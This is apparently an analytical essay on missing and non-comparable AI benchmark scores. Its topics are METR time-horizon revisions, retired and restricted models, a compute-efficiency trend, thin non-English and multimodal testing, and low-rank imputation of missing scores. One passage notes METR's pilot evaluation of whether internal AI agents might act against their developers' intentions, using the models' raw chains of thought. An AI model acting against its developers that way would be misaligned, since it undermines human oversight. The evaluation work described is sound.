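The revision changed the tasks, the software and the choice of models at the same time, but the choice of models seems to explain little of the faster trend. For the seven models in the table, a straight line through the old horizons gives a doubling time of about 174 days, and a line through the new horizons gives about 138. The doubling time still falls by about a fifth when the models are the same, as it does in METR's own comparison.

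Three models took both sets of tasks on both systems, which helps separate the tasks from the software. Their horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes on Vivaria and 41 on Inspect. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret, because changing either the tasks or the software alone cut its horizon by about a third, but changing both cut it by less than half. The confidence intervals are wide, so some of these differences may be noise. But when METR compared scores task by task on the old set, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria.

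METR concludes that the software had a relatively small effect and that most of the changes came from the tasks and random variation between runs. The March 2023 GPT-4 supports this, because it ran on Vivaria both times and its horizon still fell by 35%. (METR's note names the long-context variant, GPT-4-32k-0314, so the variant may have changed too.)

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two doubling times measure slightly different things. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept many of the old ones, so the shift is larger than it looks from the interval alone. By comparison, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times, and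 the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

Most of the apparent drop in the doubling time of horizons, from seven months to about 3.5, comes from starting the trend line later. METR's old estimates already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models released since 2024. The revision reduced that to 89 days. Some readers attributed too much of the speed-up to the revision. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, presents the revision as confirmation of the change from seven months to 3.5.

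### Releases that METR skips

METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. In May 2026, the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Open-weight models are harder to test because METR needs a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of its private tasks.

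Some pre-release evaluations are too short to run the full set of tasks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew of earlier models.

METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. This guards against hiding disappointing results, but capability can still affect which horizons are missing, because METR is least confident in estimates near the upper limit of what its tasks can measure. It did publish such an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR also prioritizes by risk, which favors the strongest models. The resulting series is suitable for tracking the frontier but represents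 typical models poorly.

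## Closed, unreleased and retired models

Anyone can still test a release that METR skipped if the model remains available, which for closed models is up to the developer. A closed model leaves a different gap in the score table depending on whether it is on sale but expensive or awkward to test, open only to selected users, available only inside the company that built it, or withdrawn from service.

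| Situation | What outsiders can still learn | Cells that stay empty for good |
|---|---|---|
| On sale, but costly or restricted | The score on almost any test they can pay for | None yet |
| Open to selected users | The developer's scores and whatever approved users publish | Tests that no approved user runs in time |
| Used only inside the company | What the developer or its invited evaluators disclose | Usually the whole row |
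| Withdrawn from service | Old scores, and new marks for saved answers | Every test that nobody ran in time |

### Models on sale

Token charges make up most of the cost of testing a closed model, and they can change quickly. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's notices, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens at its release on 10 November 2026. Both rates doubled when the introductory offer ended on 30 November. Analysts who record prices to help explain missing scores should therefore record the date of each price.

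Developers also restrict who can use a model. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, so other evaluators could no longer test them. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Such bans affect score tables because many scores in them come from rivals' documents.

Even evaluators with access may be unable to repeat an old test exactly, because a setting it used may no longer be available. One common setting is temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. The testing company Artificial Analysis normally uses a temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface programs use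 to send requests to a model. Requests that include it now fail. Google deprecated the same setting in July.

Technical failures can leave a model's score missing or lower it. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews any remaining failures by hand, and does not publish results that persistent failures have affected. However, if every service offering a closed model blocks a question, the model may get no credit for it. Artificial Analysis considers this effect too small to matter, which is probably true for most subjects, but the effect could be larger on a test about dangerous chemistry.

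### Models for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a program called Daybreak, which has had two levels of access for approved security specialists since August 2026.

Some results for models restricted to approved users are public, such as METR's time horizon for an early version of Mythos Preview and the scores developers publish. But researchers who have just released a benchmark need approval to run it on these models, or an approved user to run it for them. Approved users are also likely to run the tests relevant to their own work, so a model restricted to security specialists could end up with many cybersecurity scores and few in other subjects.

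They may not have long to run those tests. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, about two months after offering it. A deprecated model still works but is due for retirement. As of early December, Anthropic had not announced the retirement date, and it promises at least 60 days' notice only for publicly released models. OpenAI gives six months' notice for most generally available models, but warns that it may retire preview models after as little as two weeks.

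### Models inside the company

An unreleased model usually has no row in the score table, so the fill rate doesn't count its scores as missing. This doesn't affect a trend in released models, but it matters to anyone who uses that trend to judge what AI could do at a given date. If the developer later releases the model, it appears on the trend chart at its release date, which may be months after employees started using it.

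Outside evaluators have begun to get access to some of these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

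Evaluators gained closer access later in the year. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

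These arrangements may not add scores to public trend data. An evaluator can reach a well-supported judgment about risk from internal documents and a few targeted experiments, without running a standard benchmark. Even if a report includes a score, a redaction could remove the model version, the run date or details of the setup. A delay does less harm if the report gives the run date.

Testing before release has already produced usable scores. OpenAI arranged several outside assessments of GPT-5, including METR's time horizon evaluation, and GPT-5's horizon is now part of METR's public trend. It could be included because METR used its standard test and OpenAI released the model. If a model stays internal, even a published horizon would be hard to use, because the model has no release date to plot it against.

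### Models withdrawn from service

Closed models now usually stay in service for one to two years, and some for much less. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. The dates below come from the developers' schedules and from Releasebot's copy of Google's notices, and they apply to the developers' own services.

| Model | Version date | Withdrawal date | Time in service |
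|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
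| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (scheduled) | 2 months |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirms that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was shut down on 26 March 2026, an important loss for long trends. METR had already run its January 2026 tasks on a version of this model, but nobody can now run it through OpenAI's standard service on the tasks METR added in November. OpenAI also set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the models METR used as substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The early part of METR's trend therefore depends on results that outsiders cannot repeat, except for GPT-2, whose weights are public.

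Retirement also affects both models that define the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. The scale will remain usable because the old scores are still on record, but a benchmark released in 2027 will have to connect to these two models through others with scores on both old and new benchmarks.

A model withdrawn from its developer's own service may still be available elsewhere. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own withdrawal dates for Claude models, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown. An evaluator should check these routes before marking a cell as permanently empty.

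Withdrawing a model can also put a wrong score in the table. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the evaluator knows the test did not run. Google often redirects requests to a newer model instead, so the newer model's score can be recorded under the old model's name. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December.

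An evaluator who now runs a missing test on "Gemini 2.5 Pro" will thus get an answer from a model released in September 2026. If the score goes into the table under Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date of June 2025, it will probably make 2025 look too strong and the later trend too flat. The evaluator may first notice the switch on the bill, because Google charges the newer model's rates. (Google's separate cloud service typically returns an error for a retired model, according to Google's documentation from May 2026.)

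### Promises to preserve models

A retired model's missing scores can still be filled in if someone can run the model again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

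Keeping a retired model's weights does not give researchers access to them. Anthropic says the cost of offering models rises roughly in proportion to their number. It hopes to make past models publicly available again, but so far has made an exception only for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid subscribers can still use the model and researchers can request API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic makes no such commitment for its other models.

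OpenAI's deprecation schedule includes no promise to preserve weights. Google describes retired models on its cloud service as "permanently deactivated". Outsiders therefore have no assurance that they can ever test either company's retired models again, although both companies may still have the weights.

### Open-weight models and saved answers

Evaluators can re-run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but they need a copy of the weights, enough computing power, and software that still supports the model's design. A later version of that software may handle prompts or arithmetic differently, so a careful evaluator saves the version used for the original run along with the weights and the prompt format.

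In 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, a second model plays the customer. Artificial Analysis used an open-weight Qwen3 model for this role so that it could keep using the same version and control how the model ran.

Benchmarks also depend on old software. When Artificial Analysis ran the hard part of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, it left out a few tasks because of problems with external software, leaving 44. A later score on those 44 tasks is not comparable with an earlier average over the full set, even if the model has not changed.

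Many newer tests also use AI models to mark the answers, and developers withdraw those models too. Artificial Analysis replaced the markers for two of its tests after Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It uses Gemini 4 Argon, which Google will replace on 15 December, to mark a video-making test. Scores from before and after such a change may differ because of the marker.

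An evaluator that has kept a model's answers can re-mark them without access to the model. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis adopted improvements to the marking of CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, and re-marked every model's results. Re-marking can correct a retired model's old scores, but it cannot supply a score on a benchmark the model was never run on.

### A trend with estimated scores and missing compute

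An analysis from late 2025 used some estimated scores and lacked other data for closed models. The analyst tried to estimate how quickly the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability was falling. An influential earlier estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, put the decline at about threefold a year, but it covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

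The analyst took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. The calculation used thresholds on this index, at every fifth point from 5 to 65. For each threshold, the analyst:

1. found every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, which gives the efficiency frontier at that level;
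2. plotted the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates;
3. fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A slope of *s* orders of magnitude a year means the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^*s* each year. Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line, and their median slope was 1.21, or 16-fold a year. The analyst also calculated a mean using subjective weights, which gave no weight to thresholds above 45. The weighted mean was 1.76, or 57-fold a year, which the analyst rounded to 60.

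The individual results varied from twofold a year at 50 points to about 30,000-fold at 45. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix to their paper. Their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they considered the method quite unreliable.

Some of the index scores, especially for older models, were estimates, which Artificial Analysis marked on its website as awaiting independent evaluation. The data feed the analyst downloaded did not clearly label these estimates, and the analyst did not remove them by hand. A critic objected that the early part of the trend therefore came from a source nobody knew anything about.

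The analyst replied that the older scores seemed reasonable and that the results hardly changed without them. With the analysis limited to data from July 2024 onward, when most models had scores from actual tests, the median was 1.22 orders of magnitude a year (about 17-fold) and the weighted mean was 1.85 (about 71-fold).

This answers the narrow objection well, because it shows that the headline figures do not depend on scores from before July 2024. But it is a weaker test than it appears, because eight of the 12 lines contained no models from before that date. The later start could change only the other four, which carried about 40% of the weight. The test also does not rule out estimates among the later scores.

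An inaccurate score affects this method only if it moves a model across a threshold, but a small error can do that. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 in the data feed and so missed the 50-point threshold, although the website rounded its score to 50.

The other gap was in the compute data. The analysis included only models with both an index score and a compute estimate, and the developers of many closed models do not disclose enough for a good estimate. OpenAI's o1 was missing for this reason. Among the included models, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 points, in February 2025, and it took an unusually large amount of compute to train. The analyst acknowledged that o1 had reached that level earlier, plausibly with less compute. If so, Grok 3 did not belong on the efficiency frontier, and the drop from its compute to that of later models made the line too steep.

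The 45-point line has only 8 of the 68 units of weight, but its slope of 4.48 is steep enough to contribute about 30% of the weighted mean. Leaving it out reduces the mean from 1.76 to about 1.39, or from 57-fold to 25-fold a year, but barely changes the median. The analyst also re-ran the calculation without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute, and got a weighted mean of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold.

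A similar problem affected the lowest thresholds. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 on the index but had no compute estimate, so the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points was GPT-4, which scored 21.5. Starting the 5-point trend line at GPT-4 exaggerates the later fall in compute, because GPT-4 used far more compute than a score of 5 required.

Missing closed models can also bias the estimate downward. If the most efficient recent models are closed and have no compute estimates, the recorded frontier ends too high and the line is too shallow. The critic expected this to be the more common effect. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain. The analyst's own conclusion was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold, which is much less precise than the headline figure. Even so, the evidence favors a rate well above threefold for matching an existing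 level of capability. It is weaker evidence about progress at the frontier, because later developers can learn from the models that reached that level first.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the index so much that nobody can extend the analysis just by downloading newer scores. It has dropped all ten benchmarks in the version the analyst used, although two have direct successors in the current version, 5.0.1. In October 2026, almost a year after Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Artificial Analysis added HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the very hard exam Humanity's Last Exam. Unless somebody still had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, any current index figure for it must be an estimate or leave out part of the test suite.

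The change also makes it hard to check a forecast in the analysis. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute. The analyst predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about one-twentieth as much compute. By that date, Artificial Analysis had dropped seven of the ten original benchmarks from the index and stopped reporting three of them. Anyone who wants to check the forecast properly will have to run the original benchmarks on the new models.

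## Gaps in non-English and multimodal testing

A score table can have a 100% fill rate and still miss whole languages and media, because a benchmark that the compiler left out has no column. These gaps matter when readers assume that a trend in "AI capability" covers answering questions in Swahili or reading a chart, skills that the underlying benchmarks may barely test.

### Counting the columns

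Ho and colleagues list 39 benchmarks in their appendix, one more than the 38 they say they used. None is a test of a language other than English, although DeepResearch Bench includes some tasks in Chinese. Six are multimodal, meaning they involve images, audio or video as well as text: ScienceQA, VideoMME, GeoBench, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, and OSWorld and OSUniverse, in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

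The BenchPress table is broader. Zeng and Papailiopoulos class 12 of its 133 benchmarks as multimodal, and three more that need images (MathVista, MathVision and OSWorld) appear under other headings, for a total of 15, or 11%. At least seven benchmarks, about 5%, use a human language other than English. C-Eval, CLUEWSC and BrowseComp-ZH are in Chinese, while MGSM, MT-AIME2024, Multi-IF and Global PIQA cover several languages. Despite their names, SWE-bench Multilingual and Aider Polyglot test programming languages. A benchmark needed scores for only eight models to pass the filter, and the average is about 20. Two speech tests in the unfiltered collection, CoVoST2 and FLEURS, did not pass.

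Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as primarily text-based and English-language, and measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Its Multilingual Index uses about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including Yoruba and Burmese. For a score of 85% on 400 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a change of two or three points in one language may be noise. The average over all 16 languages is less noisy, but a 16-point fall in Burmese alone would lower it by only one point.

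### Which languages have tests

The most detailed recent count comes from Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, but 48 languages, or 22%, appear in only one. (The abstract gives this share as 36%, which doesn't match the paper's own count.)

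The range of tasks is just as uneven. The ten languages with the most digital text and tools have tests in a median of 14 of 15 task categories, while the 160 languages with the least typically have tests in one to three. In the lowest group, translation and text classification account for more than half of the testing, and coding for about 1%. For most of the world's languages, there are therefore too few tests to build a trend in reasoning or coding, even with access to every model.

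Many non-English tests are translations of English ones. Of the 242 datasets, 35% are translated from English and 53% consist of original material. Translated datasets tend to cover more languages, so counting each language in a dataset separately raises the translated share to 56% and lowers the original share to 36%.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reviews non-English benchmarks published from 2021 to 2024 and finds that localized tests agree better with local people's judgments (0.68) than translated tests do (0.47). A translated exam mostly tests whether a model can handle the same questions in another language, and measures little of what it knows about local law, food or schoolbooks.

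Coverage is patchy even for European languages. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) compares seven benchmarks that each cover at least nine of the European Union's 24 official languages, and only one reaches 23. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) proposes a public registry of benchmarks, on the grounds that no comprehensive overview of non-English testing exists.

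### What developers report

Developers seldom choose the same multilingual tests. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which introduces a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, also records what earlier model releases had reported:

| Model | Multilingual results in the release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MGSM |
| Llama 3.1 | MGSM; an internal multilingual version of MMLU |
| GPT-4o | Internal tests, including ARC-Easy and TruthfulQA in five African languages |
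| Mixtral 8x22B | Internal translations of ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None, although the release mentions multilingual audio |

Among these five models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 have a public test in common. Llama 3.1 and Mixtral both have scores on a version of MMLU, but their developers made those versions separately, so the scores may not be comparable.

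Later releases are not much better. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 releases from 2024 to 2026, and eight reported no multilingual test. Their table of models and multilingual datasets is 93% empty. The three most popular datasets, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appear in only four of the 23 reports, so a series built from these reports for any one dataset would have at most four points. Developers named the languages they had tested in 11 of 15 open-weight releases and one of eight closed releases.

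MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, dates from 2022 and could provide a longer series, but models may have seen its questions in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on the original questions and on nine paraphrases of each, since a model that does better on the originals has probably memorized some of them. They found signs of memorization in 45.5% of the combinations of model and language on MGSM, compared with 1% on INCLUDE, which came out in late 2024. These rates are rough, because another AI model wrote the paraphrases and may write some languages badly. Even so, part of any rise in MGSM scores could come from memorization.

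### Why evaluators skip these tests

Machine translation has made non-English test questions easy to produce. *MuBench* (2025) describes an automated system that translated well-known English benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, into 61 languages. Careful checking still takes people who know the language. For *Global MMLU*, for example, volunteers reviewed machine translations.

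Multilingual tests also cost more to run. Testing a model in 16 languages takes about 16 times as many answers as testing it in one, and models split some scripts into more tokens, which raises the price of each question. AI markers agree poorly with human markers in languages with little training data, so using them to save money may produce unreliable scores.

Text-only models cannot take image, audio or video tests, so they have no true scores on them to impute. An analyst can reasonably count these models as failing when studying what AI could do with photographs in 2023, but should leave their scores blank when measuring general capability, because zeros would make the models look weak overall.

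Some evaluators avoid missing scores by giving text-only models a different version of the test. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gives every model the extracted text but sends page images only to models that accept them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions and its text-only version has 2,158, so about 14% of the questions need an image. BenchPress lists the two versions in separate columns. If a compiler combines them in one column, a developer that adds image input to its model also changes which test the model takes, and the change in score reflects both the change to the model and the change of test.

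Tests that combine multiple languages with images are even scarcer. According to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025), a few benchmarks described as multicultural use varied images but have questions only in English. Others use the same images for every language and translate the questions, which allows direct comparison between languages.

### When the list of languages changes

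Developers and evaluators often publish one average over all the languages they tested. If the set of languages changes, that average can show Simpson's paradox, like the averages in the invented table.

Suppose a developer tests a model in five widely spoken languages in 2025, and it scores 80% in each. In 2026 the developer's new model scores 85% in each of those languages. The developer also tests the new model in nine languages with less training data, where it scores 60%. The old model would have scored 50% in those nine, but nobody tested it in them.

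| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five original languages | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Each of the nine added languages | (50) | 60 | (+10) |
| Published average | 80 | 69 | −11 |
| Average over all 14 languages | (61) | 69 | (+8) |

The published average is (5 × 85 + 9 × 60) / 14 = 69, so it falls by 11 points although the model improved in every language. Dropping difficult languages would raise the average even if the model had not improved.

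An analyst with scores for each language can compare the original five and get the direction of change right. The resulting gain of 5 points is still too low for the full set, because the added languages improved faster. Running the 2025 model on those nine languages would give the correct gain of 8 points. If only the averages are public, the analyst can do neither and should treat the two lists as different benchmarks.

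Multilingual benchmarks often cover different sets of languages. In the versions that Uppadhyay and colleagues used, MGSM covers 11 languages, MMMLU (a translation of MMLU) 14, Global MMLU 42 and INCLUDE 44. A score table should therefore have a column for each language wherever the sources report scores by language.

### Using English text scores as a substitute

The case for relying on English text scores is that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. In the BenchPress table, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with a model's overall level. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that two of the five benchmarks most closely tied to that level are Multi-IF, which gives instructions in eight languages, and Vibe-Eval, which asks about images. This ranking is partly a product of their method, because they filled the empty cells with predictions before calculating it. So a model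 that is much better than another on English text is probably also better in French and at reading charts.

It is harder to say how much better, because a model's score on one benchmark can differ from what its overall results predict. Ho and colleagues estimated a single capability number from all of each model's results and used it to predict the model's scores on individual benchmarks. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and less on multimodal tasks, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

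"Weak" is fair, since locating photographs takes geographical knowledge as well as good vision, and one such test can't represent all image tasks. But the pattern is a problem for anyone estimating missing scores, because the errors depend on the developer and won't cancel out across its models. If the lead passes from one company to another, a trend in estimated image scores could show a jump or a stall that never happened. The comparison also makes the predictions look slightly better than they are, because the capability numbers were calculated partly from the GeoBench scores. The errors would probably be larger for a model with no image scores.

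Other image tests are better predictors. In BenchPress, the best single predictor of MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, is MMMU, an exam with pictures and diagrams, with a typical error of 2.6 points. But OmniDocBench 1.5, which tests document reading, is among the five benchmarks that are hardest to predict from any other. If an evaluator can run only one more test on a model with no image scores, an image test is the better choice.

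### Predicting scores across languages

In 2023, before BenchPress, Schram, Beck and Cohn predicted scores across languages and tasks using a form of matrix completion, which estimates a table's missing entries from patterns shared by its rows and columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider this the closest predecessor to their own method.

Suppose a 2024 model gets 80% in English and 50% in Swahili on the same questions, and its 2026 successor gets 90% in English but has no Swahili score. An analyst might estimate the missing score by assuming that the gap between the languages stays the same in log-odds. The odds of a right answer in English rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. Applying the same factor to Swahili raises the odds from 1 to 2.25, which gives an estimated score of 69%.

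If the developer has since added a lot of Swahili training data, the real score might be 80%. The estimate then misses 11 of the 30 points of progress. It also shows no narrowing of the gap between the languages, because the analyst assumed the gap hadn't narrowed. More elaborate methods can detect that some models are unusually good at Swahili, but only from scores in Swahili or in languages with similar score patterns.

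Scores are hardest to predict in languages with little data, and the prediction errors there are also the hardest to measure. A held-out test hides known scores and tries to predict them. Most known scores are in languages like Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, so a low average error is mainly evidence about those languages. For the 48 languages with a single dataset, hiding that dataset leaves no scores in the language to predict from. Translated tests can also make the predictions look better than they are, because a model that answers a question correctly in English is more likely to answer it correctly in Swahili, an advantage it doesn't have on a question about Kenyan school history.

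### What a trend from English text can claim

A trend fitted to a table like that of Ho and colleagues supports a claim about how fast frontier models improved on mostly English, mostly text-based benchmarks. The links between benchmarks also make it reasonable to expect some improvement in other languages and media over the same period.

English scores cannot show whether models improved faster or slower in Yoruba than in English, or whether the gap between the two languages is closing. Those claims need scores from at least two dates on the same questions in the same languages. Claims about trends in image or speech performance likewise need repeated results on image or speech tests, with a note of which models could not take them.

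For many languages, the earlier of the two scores is missing. Anyone who still has the weights of a 2023 open-weight model can fill the gap by running a translated benchmark on it now.

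## Predicting missing scores from the scores that exist

When nobody can run a test, an analyst can estimate the missing score from existing scores. A rough estimate is enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running. Trend analysis requires more accurate estimates, because the slope changes if the estimates for the newest models are all too high or all too low.

### Filling one cell by hand

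S, the newest model in the invented table, scored 73% on Hard but has no score on Easy. Q scored 82% on Easy and 27% on Hard, a difference of 55 points. Adding 55 points to S's Hard score gives an Easy score of 128%, which is impossible.

The same calculation works in logits, which have no upper limit. Q's scores become 1.52 and −0.99, a difference of 2.51, and S's 73% becomes 0.99. Adding 2.51 to S's 0.99 gives about 3.5, which converts back to 97%, S's true score.

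A longer chain of comparisons gives the same estimate. In logits, S is 0.99 ahead of R on Hard, R is 1.99 ahead of P on Middle, and P's score on Easy is 0.49. These add up to 3.47, or 97% again. Comparisons like these can fill in all six missing scores, which brings the four models' averages within half a point of the true ones and changes the trend from less than 3 points a year to 16.

It works this well because a single factor determines every score in the table. Each model is about one logit better than the previous year's model on every benchmark, with no special strengths or weaknesses. Real models have such strengths and weaknesses, and real scores contain measurement error, so different ways of estimating the same missing score give different results. With thousands of scores, an analyst needs a method that uses all of them at once.

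### From one cell to the whole table

An early approach, published by Himmi and colleagues in 2024, imputed ranks instead of scores. It considers every complete ranking of the models that fits the recorded results on a task, treats these rankings as equally likely, and combines the tasks. On Hard, S beat R and R beat Q, so P, which has no score there, could go in any of four places. Three of them are above Q, which gives P a 75% chance of beating Q on Hard, even though Q beat P by 23 points on Middle. The method counts Q's win on Middle when it combines the tasks, but doesn't use it to estimate P's rank on Hard.

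Matrix completion uses that kind of evidence. The simplest version predicts a score by starting from the overall average and adding two offsets, one for how far the model usually scores above or below that average and one for how far scores on the benchmark usually fall above or below it.

Offsets can't account for one model being better at code and another at mathematics, so most methods add a correction. Each model and each benchmark gets a short list of numbers, with all lists the same length. The correction for a cell is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the model's list and the benchmark's list. The length of the lists is the rank of the correction, so methods that use short lists are called low-rank.

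BenchPress uses rank 2. Its filtered table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells, but the correction needs only 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 numbers. The recipe that Zeng and Papailiopoulos give has four steps:

1. Convert percentages to logits, first moving scores of 0% and 100% slightly inward because their logits are infinite. Leave other scales, such as Elo ratings, as they are.
2. Standardize each benchmark by subtracting the average of its recorded scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
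3. Fit the offsets and the rank-2 correction to the recorded cells.
4. Undo the standardization and the logits to get back to the original scale.

In standardized units, the prediction for one cell is

predicted *x* = *g* + (*a* − *g*) + (*c* − *g*) + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

where *g* is the average of all recorded scores, *a* is the model's average and *c* is the benchmark's average. The two *u*s belong to the model and the two *v*s to the benchmark. BenchPress chooses them to minimize

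sum of (recorded *x* − predicted *x*)² + 0.1 × (sum of all *u*² and *v*²).

The second term pulls the correction toward zero where few scores support it. BenchPress finds the minimum with alternating least squares. It holds the *v*s fixed and finds the best *u*s with a simple regression for each model, then holds the *u*s fixed and finds the best *v*s the same way, and repeats. The result depends on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

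After step 2 every benchmark's average is zero, so *g* and *c* drop out, leaving the model's average plus the correction. But a model's average depends on which other models took the same tests. In the invented table, S's average reflects comparisons with Q and R on Hard and with R on Newest, while the average for Easy comes from the weaker P and Q. Without the correction, this recipe predicts about 83% for S on Easy, barely above Q's 82%, although S beat Q by 46 points on Hard. The correction would have to add the other 14 points, and ten scores are too few to estimate it. BenchPress's real table is far better, with 2,604 scores, but its averages for old benchmarks still come mostly from old models.

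### Why two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores, predicted them at several ranks and chose rank 2, which gave the smallest errors in both raw percentages and logits. To check that the predictor wasn't just copying scores from near-identical sister models, they removed the newest 17 models, then used the older models and two-thirds of each removed model's scores to predict the rest. Rank 2 was still best in logits, but ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well in raw percentages.

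They also found that in blocks of the table with no gaps, two factors account for 91% to 98% of the variation among models. This evidence is weaker because the blocks are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and two factors account for at least half of the variation in any table with four columns. The block with the most benchmarks, 13, has only six models.

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) needed two factors to explain 90% of the variance in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, but eight for a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. So rank 2 probably reflects how much detail sparse public data can support, rather than how many separate abilities AI models have. Even if a third ability is real, adding a factor for it could make the predictions worse if there are too few scores to estimate it.

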